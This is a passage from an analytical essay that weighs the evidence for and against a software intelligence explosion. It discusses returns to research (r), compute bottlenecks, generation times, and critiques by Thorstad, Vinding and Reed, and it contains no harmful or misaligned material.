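| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | Ten doublings (1,024-fold) | Unlimited doublings |
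|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 98 days | 4.4 years | never |
| 1 | 1 | 30 days | 300 days | never |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 12 days | 131 days | 145 days |
| 3 | 0.63 | 4.7 days | 80 days | 81 days |

Above r = 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into a few months. Nobody expects that to happen. The equation must stop being accurate before then, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, and r has to fall as software approaches it.

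When r is below 1, progress slows but doesn't stop. With r = 0.7, software still improves 32-fold in the first 300 days, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to a year of recent progress from software and hardware combined. A "fizzle", as they call it, could therefore include a year of very fast progress, at a time when AI can already do all the work of an AI laboratory.

### Estimates of r

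Researchers can estimate r from past human research by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Eth and Davidson collected estimates that Epoch AI made this way. The central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

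These figures mostly measure efficiency, so Eth and Davidson raised them to allow for new capabilities and for improvements after pretraining, which gave a range of about 1 to 4. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips, which researchers in a software explosion would not have. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) later estimated a value of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. At the bottom of that range, each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last, and at the top, 0.6 times as long. Estimates this wide mainly show that an explosion is hard to rule out.

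The data used to estimate r are also poor, as *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) explains. Counting published papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in transformers, which came from work on images. Counting only the staff and chips of AI companies leaves out academic research. Effort outside the companies probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise r. For output, researchers have only an average rate of improvement, which hides any speeding up or slowing down.

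Ho and Whitfill's own calculation for OpenAI shows how much depends on a few rough numbers. From 2022 to 2025 the company's compute grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85, while the efficiency of language-model training grew at 1.1. Giving compute two thirds of the weight in research makes

r ≈ 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96,

almost exactly on the threshold. If training methods improved only 1.6-fold a year, the rate that the NanoGPT contest suggests, the same formula would give 0.41.

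Economists designed the underlying equation for whole economies, in which research effort grows by a few percent a year. A software explosion would multiply that effort by orders of magnitude. In the equation, a large enough workforce makes progress almost instant, even though real researchers have to wait for one experiment to finish before they can plan the next.

### Research that needs experiments

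AI systems that do research need chips to run their experiments as well as to run themselves. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two thirds of research spending at AI companies goes on compute. In a standard model of production, this makes research effort proportional to compute to the power 2/3 times labour to the power 1/3. Twice as many AI researchers on the same chips would then do only 2^(1/3), or 1.26, times as much effective research. With r = 1.4, the next doubling needs 1.64 times as much research and takes 1.30 times as long. If research effort were proportional to labour alone, it would take 0.82 times as long. An explosion would need r above 3, which is higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates.

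That model assumes that labour can always replace some of the missing experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure whether it can, using wages, chip prices, staff numbers and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek over 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how strongly a company shifts from staff to chips when chips become relatively cheaper. If σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion is then possible only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves, in which case a fixed team of people could also produce one.

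Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from the same data, depending on how they measured research compute. Chips had become much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies had greatly increased their compute per employee, which implies σ = 2.58. But models had also grown, so an experiment at close to full size had become more expensive relative to staff. When Whitfill and Wu measured research compute by the number of these experiments it could run, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

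For the second result, Whitfill and Wu had very little data on research compute. Their only figure was a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments that each company could run constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of their equation, so the estimate of σ comes entirely from how staff numbers moved with relative prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that this version could be badly wrong.

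Even if compute limits software progress, the limit might be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson calculates that with σ at about 0.83, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. If labour and compute start with equal weight, the limit is 2⁵, or 32. At σ = 0.5, the limit is only a doubling, so the strength of the bottleneck matters more than its existence. A reader of Davidson's post objected that the ratio of labour to compute has already varied by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson found this convincing against the simple version of the bottleneck, but less so against the version with near-frontier experiments.

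The dispute is mainly about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the models. Eth and Davidson think they often don't. Better software reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, and small models can predict some results of large ones, as they did for GPT-4. Plentiful AI labour could also check every experiment for mistakes beforehand and stop it as soon as the result was clear. TasteVal, where a model used compute more efficiently than human experts, gives this some support, though each attempt ran on a single chip. However, the transformer's advantage grows with scale, so small trials would have underestimated it. Ho and Whitfill suggest settling the question by randomly assigning researchers different amounts of compute and comparing how much each group discovers.

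### The length of a cycle

In the r model, each improvement can be used immediately to find the next, but in practice an AI can't benefit from a better training method until someone has trained a model with it. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time each cycle of improvement takes the "generation time" and argues that it determines which kinds of explosion are possible.

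The first nuclear reactor illustrates how much this delay can matter. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes Enrico Fermi's 1942 pile in Chicago, in which each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. Its output doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons appeared only after a delay. With the same multiplication but no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

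If each generation of AI takes three months, and quality doubles in the first generation, quadruples in the second, rises eightfold in the third and so on, then after two years quality has grown by a factor of 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. This growth is far faster than exponential, but quality is still finite at every date. Quality can reach infinity at a finite date, which Ord calls singular growth, only if infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. They would fit into two years if they took 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, but would not fit into any finite time if they took 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, because the sum of that series grows without limit.

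Eth and Davidson considered splitting gains in software efficiency between shorter training runs and larger models. If software becomes 30 times as efficient, a developer can use a factor of 3 to shorten training and the remaining factor of 10 to make the model larger. If the first training run takes two months and each later one is 10% shorter, any number of successive runs fits within 20 months. But the gains used to shorten training can't also improve the model, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time each generation takes can get arbitrarily close to zero.

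If the time between AI generations can't fall below some minimum, growth is less explosive but can still be fast. With a minimum of one month and a doubling of quality each generation, software would improve about 4,000-fold a year. Ord expects growth to speed up while AI shortens the cycle, settle into a faster exponential once the cycle can't get any shorter, and then level off. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speedup would be dangerous, since it would bring a decade of progress every year.

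Whether growth is singular also depends on how the loop behaves over its whole future. A measured r above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, but it can't show how long r will stay above 1 or how short a generation can become.

### Ideas that get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad similarly objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with one example, the difference between Alan Turing and an average person. Turing worked when computing was new and easy discoveries remained. Research gets harder as the easy discoveries are made, just as the fish left in a pond that is never restocked are the hardest to catch. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Better researchers can't remove this difficulty, because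 it comes from the problem itself.

Thorstad is right that returns diminish, but the r model already includes this. Even at r = 1.5, every doubling needs 59% more research than the last. An explosion can happen while ideas get harder to find, but it requires the workforce to grow faster than the difficulty.

One of Thorstad's own examples shows both a steep fall in research productivity and returns well above the threshold. From 1971 to 2014, the research needed to keep Moore's law going rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in the same period, so r was about 5, which agrees with Davidson and colleagues' estimate for hardware. Both figures count all research spending, including equipment, and research labour alone would have had a smaller effect.

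Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess and weather prediction. Whether gains look linear depends on the scale. As Ord notes, a chess rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, so a steady rise in ratings means an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale measures how much an improvement speeds up the next round of AI research, which is the quantity that matters in the r model.

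Thorstad's objection is more serious when applied to how long high returns can last. A well-known 1960 model fitted the past growth of world population and projected an infinite population by 2026, but growth slowed. Eth and Davidson accept that r must eventually fall to zero, but think the limit could be far away. On a very rough estimate, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while growing up. The largest recent training run used an estimated 1.3 × 10²⁷, so matching the brain would take about ten doublings of efficiency, and there is no reason to think that the brain is the best possible design. This comparison leaves out what evolution built into the brain before birth, so it is weak evidence about how easily researchers could find those ten doublings.

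### What the single variable measures

Eth and Davidson define S by its effect on AI research, although it resembles the single scale of intelligence that critics object to. A new capability counts as a doubling of S if it helps AI research as much as doubling the number of AI copies would. One number can summarise a research team's output even if that output depends on dozens of unrelated skills. S is likewise a measure of results, not a lever that anyone can set directly.

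The definition works only once AI can do every essential part of research. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would have little effect on the world, so there must be abilities that no number of copies can replace. Ord calls the standard model an efficiency explosion because it describes growth in the number of AI workers more directly than growth in their intelligence.

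Yudkowsky doesn't think the argument needs an exact definition of intelligence, just as people could ask why fire is hot before they knew what fire was. The important quantity is the return on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much problem-solving ability a system gains by using its present abilities to improve itself. The system can be a group, and it can improve by rewriting its code, building a successor, designing a better chip factory or earning money to rent more servers. The argument doesn't require the system's abilities to have a common cause.

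Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* also looks at the whole system but reaches the opposite conclusion. New technology comes from an enormous collection of tools and people, and parts of that collection have exceeded unaided human abilities for decades. Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam on Intel, which used its own chips to design faster ones. Despite this feedback loop, the company's growth slowed as it got larger. Vinding argues that if a million times as many agents suddenly worked on software, hardware and energy would soon hold them back, so an intelligence explosion would have to be an explosion of the whole economy.

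Intel is good evidence that a feedback loop alone isn't enough for rapid growth. But faster chips did not double the number of Intel's engineers, while in the software model each doubling of S doubles the research workforce. Vinding's point about hardware is the compute bottleneck again, and it can't show that growth would stay slow without a value for σ. The more general point, that progress depends on many specialised abilities, is compatible with both rapid and slow growth.

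The range of abilities still matters, because the skills that don't improve limit the overall speedup. If AI research uses twelve skills that each take an equal share of the time, making three of them instantaneous speeds up research only 1.33-fold, while making eleven instantaneous speeds it up 12-fold. The loop therefore requires nearly all the important research skills to improve, though not equally or for the same reason.

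If a single lever such as scaling improves many abilities at once, AI researchers don't have to know which skill is holding them back or how to test it. This would help most with abilities that are hard to name or measure, such as noticing that an experiment addresses the wrong question. But developers don't need a broad lever when they know which skill is weak. They can build training tasks for it or give the model a tool, then move on to the next. Many separate improvements would work as well as one general improvement, provided that AI could keep making all of them.

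The scaling experiments apply more directly to the two chip loops, where compute actually increases, than to the software loop, where the chips stay fixed. In the software loop, a more efficient network design acts like extra compute and should improve many abilities at once, but a set of practice problems for debugging may improve little else.

Breadth also matters for how an explosion in AI research would affect other abilities. In Chalmers's version of the argument, G could be skill at AI research and H the abilities that people care about, and the argument needs a link between the two. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that this link is strong. Reed argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that for most jobs there is plenty of writing about the work but no record of someone doing it. On this view, AI researchers confined to a data centre could raise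 test scores without learning to run a company or design a useful drone, because the information they need would come only from customers, soldiers and other people using the results.

The controlled experiments partly support Reed. Models trained only on general web text stayed at chance on code and mathematics even as their compute grew, so a more efficient method would probably not have helped much without better data. However, o1 improved on GPT-4o in most exam subjects, not only mathematics, so some skills carry over, at least to other exam questions. Reed's argument is more convincing for work such as finding a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, where the needed data don't exist yet and a single trial can take years.
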